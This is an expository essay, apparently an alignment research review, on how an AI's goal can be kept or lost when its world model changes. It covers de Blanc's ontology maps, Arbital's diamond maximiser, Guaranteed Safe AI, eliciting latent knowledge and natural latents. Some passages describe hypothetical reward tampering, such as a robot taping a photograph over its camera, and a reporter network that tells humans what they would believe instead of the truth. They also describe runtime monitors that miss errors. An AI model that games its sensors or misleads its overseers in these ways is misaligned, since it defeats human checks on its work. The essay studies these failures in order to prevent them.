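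In harder cases, the goal's variable may be missing from the new model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as cases where objects that people value turn out not to be part of better models. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval engineer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to get rid of them. When the machine learns about bacteria and viruses, no obvious rule turns the old category into the new one. Pärnpuu treats this as a special case because the original goal was already faulty, but the example is still useful because the engineer's underlying aim of reducing disease still makes sense in the new model.

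A variable can also split. The blog post *technical model refinement formalism* gives a precise account of this. A map q takes states of the new model to the old states they fall under, and a new reward function R* must agree with the old one, R:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

If the new model only adds detail, the equation determines the whole reward. For example, a model that also records the ball's temperature can give the same reward as before at every temperature. But some new states may not correspond to any old state, and the equation doesn't assign those a reward. Suppose the old model could represent only whole balls, and the new one can represent a ball sawn in half. "Some of the ball is in the box", "most of the ball is in the box" and "all of the ball is in the box" were equivalent in every situation the old model could describe, but they are not equivalent for a ball in halves. The post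 calls a reward "splintered" when there is no single natural way to extend it.

When one concept in the old model splits into several in the new one, the goal should sometimes cover all of them. Two people who burn their hands have different brain activity, and Pärnpuu argues that an agent should recognise both as being in pain. A goal of reducing pain that was tied to one pattern of activity would leave out everyone with a different pattern.

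Two variables can merge if the new ontology is coarser in some respect. Suppose the goal is to keep the red ball in the box and the blue ball out of it, and the new model was trained on tasks where colour never mattered. The model may represent the situation the designers want and the one with the balls swapped as the same state. Then no U′ can be right about both, because a function gives each state only one value. The Othello networks that grouped boards by their legal next moves would have this problem with a goal about a disc that doesn't affect those moves.

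Finally, a name can survive the replacement but refer to something else in the new model. Pärnpuu takes an example from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for the motion of planets but that their concepts are not logically related, even where they share a word such as "mass". Feyerabend's claim is probably too strong, since physicists can derive Newton's equations as an approximation to Einstein's at low speeds. At high speeds, though, someone has to decide whether a goal about "mass" refers to rest mass or relativistic mass. Physicists have used the word for both, and the two differ by about 15% at half the speed of light.

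The same thing happens in databases. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) compares ontologies behind British and NATO defence data, two of which have a class called "event". The documentation warns that the two classes mean different things, but two standard matching programs treated them as equivalent. Read as logic, the programs' full sets of matches created 87 and 214 new classes that nothing could belong to. The study also found that simply declaring similar classes equivalent can create 100 such classes and still pass the usual test for contradictions. Engineers wrote and named everything in these ontologies, so matching them should be much easier than matching a hand-written ontology to a learned one.

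People's concepts can change too. Pärnpuu describes a health system whose designers define a human being by DNA, body parts and normal temperature ranges. That definition might work today but fail for people with artificial limbs and brain implants. The system would fail because its ontology stayed fixed.

### How bad a failed transfer could be

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, sorted the possible outcomes by danger in a 2011 typology that Pärnpuu reproduces:

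| Effect of the shift | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The world becomes incomprehensible to the AI | Very unlikely | None |
| The goal is scrambled and the AI can't influence how well it does | Unclear how likely | Low |
| The goal is scrambled but the AI can influence how well it does | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| The old goal gains a lot of noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
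| The old goal gains some noise | Some precautions may still be useful | High |

These ratings are one person's judgement about hypothetical systems, and no experiments support them. The most useful idea in the table is that a nearly right goal can be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one, because people may take much longer to notice the error. The "low" rating seems too optimistic. An agent that sees almost no way to affect its score might still collect resources in case it finds one, and a scrambled goal does not in itself make an agent shut down quietly.

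### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's proposal keeps the utility function U unchanged and translates the states. A map φ: O₁ → O₀ takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, and the transferred goal is U∘φ. To value a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and looks up its value. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its value is the weighted average of theirs.

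The method must find φ without relying on anyone to explain what the states mean. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two ontologies can have different states, but the agent must have the same actions and sensors in both.

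If the two models differed only in the labels on their states, φ should simply relabel them, and if they are nearly the same it should nearly do so. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let either model stand in for the other:

- **Movement:** translate a new state into the old ontology, apply an action there and translate the result back. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ.
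- **Sensors:** translate a new state into the old ontology and predict the sensor reading there. The outcome, A₀φ, should be close to A₁.

The same tests apply in reverse, which gives four terms to minimise:

mismatch = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the translated predictions are exactly right, and it grows as they give lower probability to what the other model predicts. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, which would multiply matrices of incompatible sizes, but the paper's text describes the comparison correctly.)

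### A corridor with one place too many

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the mismatch until no small change helped. The best φ from ten runs was:

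| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's original goal was to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying U by this matrix gives the matrix's bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which is the transferred goal. The agent should now stand at the new right end, which is also the answer most people would give.

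The right end is an easy target, however, because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose the goal were instead to stand at the second place from the left, U = (0, 1, 0, 0). The transferred goal is then the second row, (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The second place keeps its full value, but the middle place, which nobody valued, is now worth slightly more than half as much. An agent that can walk to the second place without giving anything up will still do so. But if it must choose between the middle place for certain and a 50% chance of the second place, with a 50% chance of nothing, it will choose the middle.

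The half comes from the corridor's geometry. In the old model, the second place was one step from the left end and two from the right. In the new one, no place fits both descriptions, because the second place is one step from the left end and the middle is two steps from the right. The right answer depends on why the designers chose the old second place, and the matrices don't contain that information. If the designers chose it because it was near a socket by the left wall, the new second place is right. If they chose it because it was two steps from a door on the right, they want the middle, and the map gives full value to the wrong place.

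The damage also depends on the goal. If the designers wanted the agent to be anywhere between the two ends, so U = (0, 1, 1, 0), the transferred goal is (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0), which is correct apart from a rounding error.

In the opposite case, the agent believes in five places and finds only four. De Blanc's second map, φ⁻¹, can translate the goal here because the mismatch formula treats the two ontologies symmetrically. A goal of standing in the middle of five places becomes (0, 0.270, 0.283, 0) over the four. Merging places can therefore change how much a goal counts against other goals, as well as which places it favors. The most the agent can now get from this goal is 0.283 instead of 1, so a second goal worth 0.5, which the agent would previously have sacrificed, now takes priority.

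### What a good match can't guarantee

Even the best map in the example is only approximate. If the agent steps left from the new middle place, it should reach the new second place, but translating through the old model gives that result a probability of only about 35% and gives the left end 51%. De Blanc notes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, but the middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time and as each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

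The search can also stop at different answers. De Blanc's program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, and ten runs aren't enough to show that the best of them is the best possible. Even a perfect search might not find a single best map. In the shrinking corridor, the agent slightly prefers the third place (0.283) to the second (0.270). Flipping the corridor left to right gives a mirror-image map that has exactly the same mismatch but reverses that preference. Two identical agents could therefore go to different places because their searches started from different random numbers.

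De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. Each map in the corridor example needs only 20 numbers, but a model with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would need about a billion billion. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, so it can't be applied to the latent states of systems such as V-JEPA and Dreamer unless somebody first divides them into a finite set. De Blanc lists continuous models as future work, along with changes of sensors, motors and time steps.

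The most serious problem is that the method matches structure, and people don't value things for their place in a structure. A faster computer wouldn't solve this. Suppose a museum has an original painting and a perfect copy, and that in the model both behave identically and look the same to every sensor. A map that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't, but the museum's owners care a great deal which painting is the original. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference to φ, so labeling a state "original" wouldn't help.

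The method does worse when an old variable has no counterpart in the new model. Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to some mixture of old states. The method therefore can't conclude that nothing in the new model is a witch. It would instead match witches to whatever in the new model has the most similar behaviour and sensor readings to witches in the old one, which could well be the people whom neighbours used to accuse. Designers might take a large remaining mismatch as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't set a threshold or say what an agent should do above it.

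Even a correct map sometimes leaves more than one way to interpret the goal. Pärnpuu changes the corridor into a grid whose top row is one square longer than the rest, and puts the agent in the second row, where it can still only move left and right. "The right end" could now mean the last square in the agent's row or the rightmost square in the whole grid, which the agent can't reach. More accurate information about the grid won't determine which square the designers meant.

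*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under stronger assumptions, a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in any other model that makes the same predictions. This result does not apply to the corridor, because the four-place and five-place models make different predictions. The agent changed models because the old one was wrong.

De Blanc hoped to avoid a crisis while the agent is running. The programmer would write U for one ontology that people understand, describe a family of other ontologies, and have a program translate U into each of them before anyone switches the agent on. The agent could then be uncertain about which ontology is right and still have a value for every state. This is sensible if the alternatives are corridors of different lengths, but the programmer has to describe the family in advance, and nobody knows the variables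 of a learned ontology until training has finished.

### Goals about sensor readings

Designers can avoid translation if they define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings. A camera image is the same grid of pixels whatever model the agent uses to interpret it, so a goal about images still has defined variables when the model is replaced. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, whatever hypothesis about the world it currently favours.

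De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. It may also be easier for the agent to manipulate the system that produces the signal than to do the work. *Ontology identification*, a reference page, similarly distinguishes getting AIXI to show its webcam pictures of diamonds from getting it to make diamonds. The box robot could satisfy "the camera shows a ball in a box" by taping a photograph over the lens. And once the box is closed, success and failure look the same in the current image, so a goal about that image can't distinguish them.

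Goals of roughly this kind are already in use. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, plans towards a photograph of the finished task. Designers who replace the encoder can feed the same photograph into the new one, which is an advantage over a goal written with named variables. But the new encoder then determines which scenes count as close to the photograph, so the goal can change even though the photograph stays the same. If the new encoder drops small objects from its latent state, photographs of an open box with and without a tiny ball in it will have nearly the same encoding, and the robot will treat either scene as success.

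## Would a fixed ontology keep the goal stable?

An ontological crisis begins when an agent replaces one ontology with another. Designers could prevent this by building an agent that can describe the world only in the variables its goal uses. The goal would then always be defined, but it might no longer refer to what the designers had in mind.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, sets the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. This goal has an unusually exact definition, in which a carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds with four other carbon atoms. If designers can't make this goal refer to the right thing, they will probably do no better with human welfare.

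The first candidate is a version of AIXI that treats every computer program below a certain length and running time as a possible explanation of its camera readings. Designers know that such a program's output is a prediction of the next reading, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. A program that predicts perfectly may contain a detailed model of the room, but there is no general rule for finding the part of that model that represents the diamonds.

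The second candidate, AIXI-atomic, has a hardcoded ontology. Its only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, roughly as a physicist of 1900 would have described them. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to, so the utility function can count the type-6 atoms bound to four others of type 6. The designers also supply a fixed rule for turning simulated light into camera readings.

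Restricting a diamond-making agent to hypotheses about classical atoms might keep its goal stable if the universe really consisted of them. In our universe, the agent eventually sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describe a carbon atom as a nucleus surrounded by electrons, so it settles on the simplest classical universe that would produce the same readings. According to Arbital, that universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world it believes exists outside the computer. It is unclear what this would lead it to do in the real world.

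Such an agent behaves exactly as if it believed in quarks but didn't care about anything made of them. Suppose an agent did consider universes made of quarks, but gave them all the same value c. If their total probability is q, then

value of action a = Σₕ P(h) D(h, a) + qc

where h runs over the universes with basic carbon atoms and D is the amount of diamond that the action produces there. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Even if q is 99.9999%, the agent acts entirely on the remaining one in a million.

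Designers today could hardcode quantum physics instead, which would prevent this particular failure. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. Even without new physics, a practical system would probably run into trouble much sooner, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Attempts at a repair

A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and lists no candidate formula for it, overlooking de Blanc's map between ontologies, which only works for small, finite models.

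One suggestion is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language that is general enough to describe any environment but structured enough to search. A dynamic Bayesian network, for example, records which variables cause which others over time. With luck, the best explanation in this language would have a category for diamond, and the designers would only have to find it. But the best network might simulate some other program, and the category for diamond would again be hard to find.

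Designers could find the category by describing its structure. They would search the model for something made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs that shares Xs with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. This should pick out carbon atoms in diamond, with electrons, protons and neutrons as the Xs, Ys and Zs. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed. The method requires a good guess about how the model will represent carbon, and designers may build choices into the description without noticing. For example, requiring six neutrons restricts the search to carbon-12. About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so if an atom and its four neighbours must all be carbon-12, roughly 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond wouldn't count.

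Arbital compares this sort of choice to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide whether the definition includes chimpanzees, and neuroscience won't determine the answer.

Designers could also define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The entry's objection is that an AI might conclude that a distant superintelligence is simulating it and is therefore the cause of its pictures. A simpler example of a similar problem is a photograph of a diamond taped over the camera lens.

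Finally, the agent could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but if it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any once it models the universe as quantum fields. A commenter on the entry disagrees, arguing that an agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. The commenter also considers writing "diamond" into a hand-made model of the world an obvious dead end. That seems right, but it is an argument for learned concepts, and designers would then have to check that the agent had learned the right ones.

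### Why there might be no crisis

A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 typology argued that an agent like AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. If its prior and its goal use the same ontology, it cannot abandon that ontology. Given contrary evidence, it will become increasingly confused or, if the ontology is expressive enough, model the new facts in the old vocabulary. The utility function applies unchanged in both cases. The commenter conceded that the goal might no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended, and doubted that anyone would build an AI this way.

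The argument is correct but incomplete. AIXI-atomic is an example of the second outcome, because its goal is stable but refers to diamonds in a universe that doesn't exist.

De Blanc's corridor shows both outcomes on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent's model is fixed at four places, but the real corridor has five. The agent starts at the left end and moves right three times. According to its model, it should be at the right end, but it is one place short and receives the signal for the middle of the corridor.

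Every entry in de Blanc's matrices is 0 or 1, so the model doesn't allow for error. To update its beliefs, the agent multiplies the probability of being in each place by the probability of seeing the signal there, then divides by the total. The fourth place has probability 1 but never produces the middle signal, and the other places have probability 0, so the total for that signal is 0 and the update is undefined.

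Now suppose the model allows each move a 1% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The agent also saw the middle signal after its first two moves, so its beliefs after the third are:

| Place in the model | Before the third signal | After the third signal |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Third | 1.98% | 99.5% |
| Fourth (right end) | 98.01% | 0% |

The agent concludes that a move failed. It moves right again, sees the signal for the right end and stops in the correct place, even though no one translated its goal.

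However, the agent's predictions are less accurate, because every crossing takes four moves and its model predicts three. If the agent could adjust the failure rate to fit its experience of crossing from left to right, it would settle on 25%, or one failure per crossing, even though moves in the corridor never fail. De Blanc sets this kind of design aside because an agent with a fixed ontology is "not a very powerful agent".

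The goal isn't always stable either. Suppose the designers want the agent to stand at the second place from the left. If it starts at the left end, it moves right once and reaches the correct place. If it starts at the right end, it moves left twice, becomes 99% sure it has reached the second place, and stops in the middle of the real corridor. It sees the signal it expects on both trips. The utility function is still (0, 1, 0, 0), but the real place it corresponds to now depends on where the agent started.

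### Predicting with one model and judging with another

A compromise is to let the agent predict with whatever model works best but assign value only in terms of the original concepts. People seem to do something similar. For example, someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants the same things from it.

The agent could translate each predicted outcome into the old variables and apply the goal to the result. This keeps the accuracy of the new model, but it requires a translation such as de Blanc's map, with its problems. It also loses coverage, because anything the old ontology can't express has no effect on a plan's value. If the box robot's original model contains only a ball and a box, a plan that keeps the ball in the box and burns down the house scores the same as one that just keeps the ball in the box, even if the learned model predicts the fire.

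Alternatively, the agent could run its plan through the old model and apply the goal to whatever that model predicts. This avoids translating states, since the actions are the same in both models, but the old model's predictions are less accurate. In the four-place model, moving right three times and moving right four times both lead to the right end. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer four moves, which works, over three, which stops one step short.

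### Linking several levels of description

Engineers use different ontologies for different problems. They think about wings when they study how an aeroplane flies, and about atoms when they study the chemistry of its fuel. Arbital suggests that an agent's goal might bind to a map with several such levels, but adds that nobody had proposed a formal way to reason with such a map, even one that assumed infinite computing power.

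Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest building approximate models out of one another, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as particles. In the most ambitious version, each coarse model would be a "sound abstraction" of the underlying physics, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen in the detailed model. In a simple case without probabilities, the condition is

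a(f(x)) ∈ g(a(x))

Here f gives the next detailed state, a gives the coarse description of a state, and g gives the set of coarse states that may come next.

The coarse states for the corridor could be "left end", "middle" and "right end". Moving right from the middle leads to either the middle or the right end, whether the corridor has four places or five. Discovering a fifth place therefore doesn't change the coarse description, and a goal of standing at the right end stays the same.

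This model is less precise. Designers can use it to prove that an agent at the right end will stay there if it keeps moving right, but not that the agent will ever get there, because the model allows it to remain in the middle forever. They also can't state the goal of standing at the second place from the left.

Abstractions of real physics would be far harder to produce, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect them to require an immense amount of computation. They also point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. For human behaviour, they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and checking that the system is safe for all of them. A wider set is more likely to include what people actually do, but less can be proved about the system's safety. In the comments on *In response to critiques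 of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

### Proofs about an explicit world model

These abstractions are part of a broader proposal to prove that AI systems are safe. The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that either proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. For the box robot, the specification could be in(ball, box). The robot's controller could be a network that nobody understands, because the verifier only needs to establish what its actions would do in the world model.

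Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data, such as Dreamer 4, would be at level 1. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and people check whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world.

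The level 4 or 5 rating for models that engineers write by hand seems too generous. The four-place corridor model is handwritten and anyone can read it, but it is wrong.

A proof can allow for some error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. Using the bound also requires knowing ε, which limited testing can underestimate. An engineer who tested the four-place model by taking one or two steps from the left end would find no errors.

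In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach just moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar worry by noting that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But that AI might use a learned model that people can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

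Their main protection against a wrong model is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring tests that model. A critic quoted in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was therefore unfair to call monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anybody who believed they had a guarantee. In the corridor, a monitor would detect the unexpected middle signal after three moves from the left end, but it would miss the error on the trip from the right end to the "second" place, where the agent stops in the wrong spot even though every signal matches the prediction.

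### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. The first plan included a dedicated team to build AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped this part because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

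In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that the agency moved £18 million to the tools themselves. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

The revised plan rules out a single fixed ontology. Ammann writes that hard-coding any one modelling language "would prematurely cap the scope of potential applications". The programme is trying to develop a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which people and AI systems can combine differential equations, probabilistic models and other formalisms. This might make it easier to replace one model with another, but a shared format doesn't determine what a goal in the old model should mean in the new one. In fields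 such as ecology and economics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann expects that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people designed the ontology of software. They defined what a program's variables and instructions are, so a model of them can be almost exact. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

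Even here, the match isn't perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one such attack, RowHammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring row. A proof about software typically assumes that a bit changes only when a program writes to it, but real memory stores bits as tiny electrical charges that can leak.

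## Can a goal be found inside a learned model?

Even when the ontology is learned during training, designers can still look for in(ball, box) in the latent state afterwards. The obvious method is to have people watch videos of the robot and label whether the ball is in the box, then train a second network, called a reporter, to predict their labels from the latent state. A probe is a very simple reporter. A planner can then predict the outcome of each plan, run the reporter on the prediction, and keep the plans for which it outputs "yes".

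The trouble is that the labels come from people, who see only what the camera shows.

### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, but the problem is the same for a ball in a box. To predict the camera's video well from the robot's actions, a world model has to represent in its latent state anything that affects the video, including a photograph taped over the lens.

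Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" infers the ball's location from the latent state. A "human simulator" infers what a person watching the predicted video would say.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in the open box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball on the floor | No | No | No |
| Ball on the floor, photograph taped crookedly over the lens | No | No | No |
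| Ball on the floor, photograph filling the view exactly | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

On the first three rows the two reporters have identical training loss, so the labels can't determine which one training finds. Adding the fourth row gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistaken label and the direct translator doesn't. A planner that relied on the human simulator would rate the perfect photograph as highly as the real ball.

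Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with clear answers. They exclude the case of a ball sawn in half but include the case of the ball on the floor, which is clearly not in the box. The world model's prediction depends on that fact.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

One remedy is to take labels from whoever operates the robot. An operator who taped up the photograph knows where the ball is, even if an onlooker doesn't. But a reporter could fit these labels too, by simulating an ideal onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would fail only on tricks that exploit facts nobody knows, such as an unfamiliar way to corrupt the camera's memory chips.

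AI assistants might teach people those facts. Christiano and colleagues answer that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring it by doing science. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may need far less training than one that can also explain why. People could instead adopt the best predictive model and use it to help label videos, but that model may have no variable for a ball. They would then have accurate predictions but still no way to translate the model's variables into human concepts.

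Designers can also penalise the reporters they don't want. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a rule for finding the ball, so a penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe and the rule takes 100, so the penalty favours the translator. If a larger world model describes the scene atom by atom, the rule might take 10,000 units, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

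A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although a translator can save time by reusing the world model's computations. Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is more promising, if the training questions are hard enough for the time saved to matter.

Another idea is to reward reporters that need only the early steps of the world model's computation. A translator can stop once the model has worked out where the ball is, while a human simulator has to wait for the finished video. But suppose the robot tapes up the photograph first and decides later whether to remove the ball. Once the photograph is up, a person will certainly say "yes", so a reporter rewarded for finishing early could answer "yes" before the robot has decided.

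The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes contest proposals that use pairs of worlds with identical video. The ball is in the box in one world and gone in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so these proposals reward reporters that respond to the difference. But a reporter might distinguish the two worlds without being accurate, for example if it based its answers on the temperature of the floor.

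These objections are all hypothetical, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case and reject any proposal with a conceivable counterexample. Their analysis therefore shows that the labels permit a human simulator, but it gives much less evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

### When a variable refers to nothing

The vault problem assumes that the right answer exists. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* drops that assumption. Human values are functions of latent variables in human world models, because what people want depends mostly on things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and very little on raw sensory data. People also care about the actual state of those things, not just their estimate of it. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what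 an AI should do about that wish if there are no ghosts.

An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables in the person's goal. De Blanc's agent faces the same difficulty when its ontology changes, except that here the old ontology is in a person's head, where designers cannot read or choose it.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI could conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead requires them to predict the consequences, which is what they wanted the AI to do.

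Observing people's choices can't reveal everything they care about either. A person may care about strangers they will never affect, and none of that person's choices would show it.

Wentworth thinks some variables are unlike "ghost". Trees, for example, share a pattern, and examining one tree helps predict others, so an AI with a very different world model would still have a reason to represent that pattern.

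### Could a program find the translation by itself?

According to one argument, full automation is implausible. Suppose a program takes a world model and a set of easy labelled cases, and returns a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no" and correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Designers could add the new cases to the labels and run the program again. They could also accept a "yes" from any of the reporters, which is safe because none ever gives a false "yes". If the program always succeeds and suitable world models are always available, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

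Some of those cases seem to require more than facts. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use food whose molecules have the usual handedness. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Whether mirroring matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the labels covered only plain facts about ordinary ones, so it is unclear where the program got this information.

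One reply is that the program doesn't need it, because the reporter can decline to answer in strange cases and a planner that accepts only a definite "yes" will avoid them. Another is that the argument moves from questions with clear answers to cases where the meaning of "healthy" is in doubt, and a program can succeed on the first kind without succeeding on the second.

These replies seem right as far as they go, and the argument isn't a proof of impossibility. It also doesn't show that the process would get far, since each round might add only one case. The safety condition is very demanding too. If each reporter had an independent 1% chance of breaking it, a hundred reporters would all meet it only 37% of the time. But the dog is still a problem for anyone who wants the reporter to stop at the right point, because a person who had never heard of molecular handedness would have said the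 dog was clearly healthy.

### Natural latents

The optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself pushes very different learners towards the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give one version of it a mathematical form. Two models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

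- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
- redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, neither observation helps to predict the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable region is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, knowing about the molecules in one region tells us almost nothing more about those in a distant one.

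If one model has a natural latent variable Λ, and the other model's latent variables satisfy mediation, then Λ must be a function of those latent variables. Each observation alone determines Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given the other model's latent variables. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so those latent variables must fix the value of Λ.

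The converse also holds, because the second model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable. A variable that translates into every such model must therefore be readable from each observation alone.

The result also holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result in one batch nearly always matches the majority in the other, so knowing one leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

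In the ball example, let X₁ be a morning video and X₂ an afternoon video. The lid is open for part of each, and nobody moves the ball in between. Either video alone shows whether the ball is in the box, so in(ball, box) is redundant. It doesn't mediate, because the videos also share the box's colour and the camera's position. The proof still applies because it requires redundancy only of the fact being translated and mediation only of the model that receives it. Any model that fully accounts for the connection between the two videos must therefore contain in(ball, box) in some form.

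If the lid stays shut all afternoon, the second video no longer shows whether the ball is there, so redundancy fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Putting a photograph over the lens has the same effect. The theorem is therefore least useful for facts that people can't check for themselves, which are the ones a reporter is supposed to reveal.

The theorem also guarantees only that some function exists, not a way to find it, and the function might be far too complicated for a probe. A natural latent need not exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says this literature has big gaps and too few examples worked out precisely. Chairs would be a hard example, because stools, recliners and aeroplane seats have little in common physically except that a person can sit on them.

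### Do learners converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different minds learn similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have most of the concept. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

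In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, a network's context length determined whether Newton's variables or Kepler's were easier to read from it. Each set can be calculated from the other, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. But it shows that a designer's variable can be much harder to find in one network than in another with the same information.

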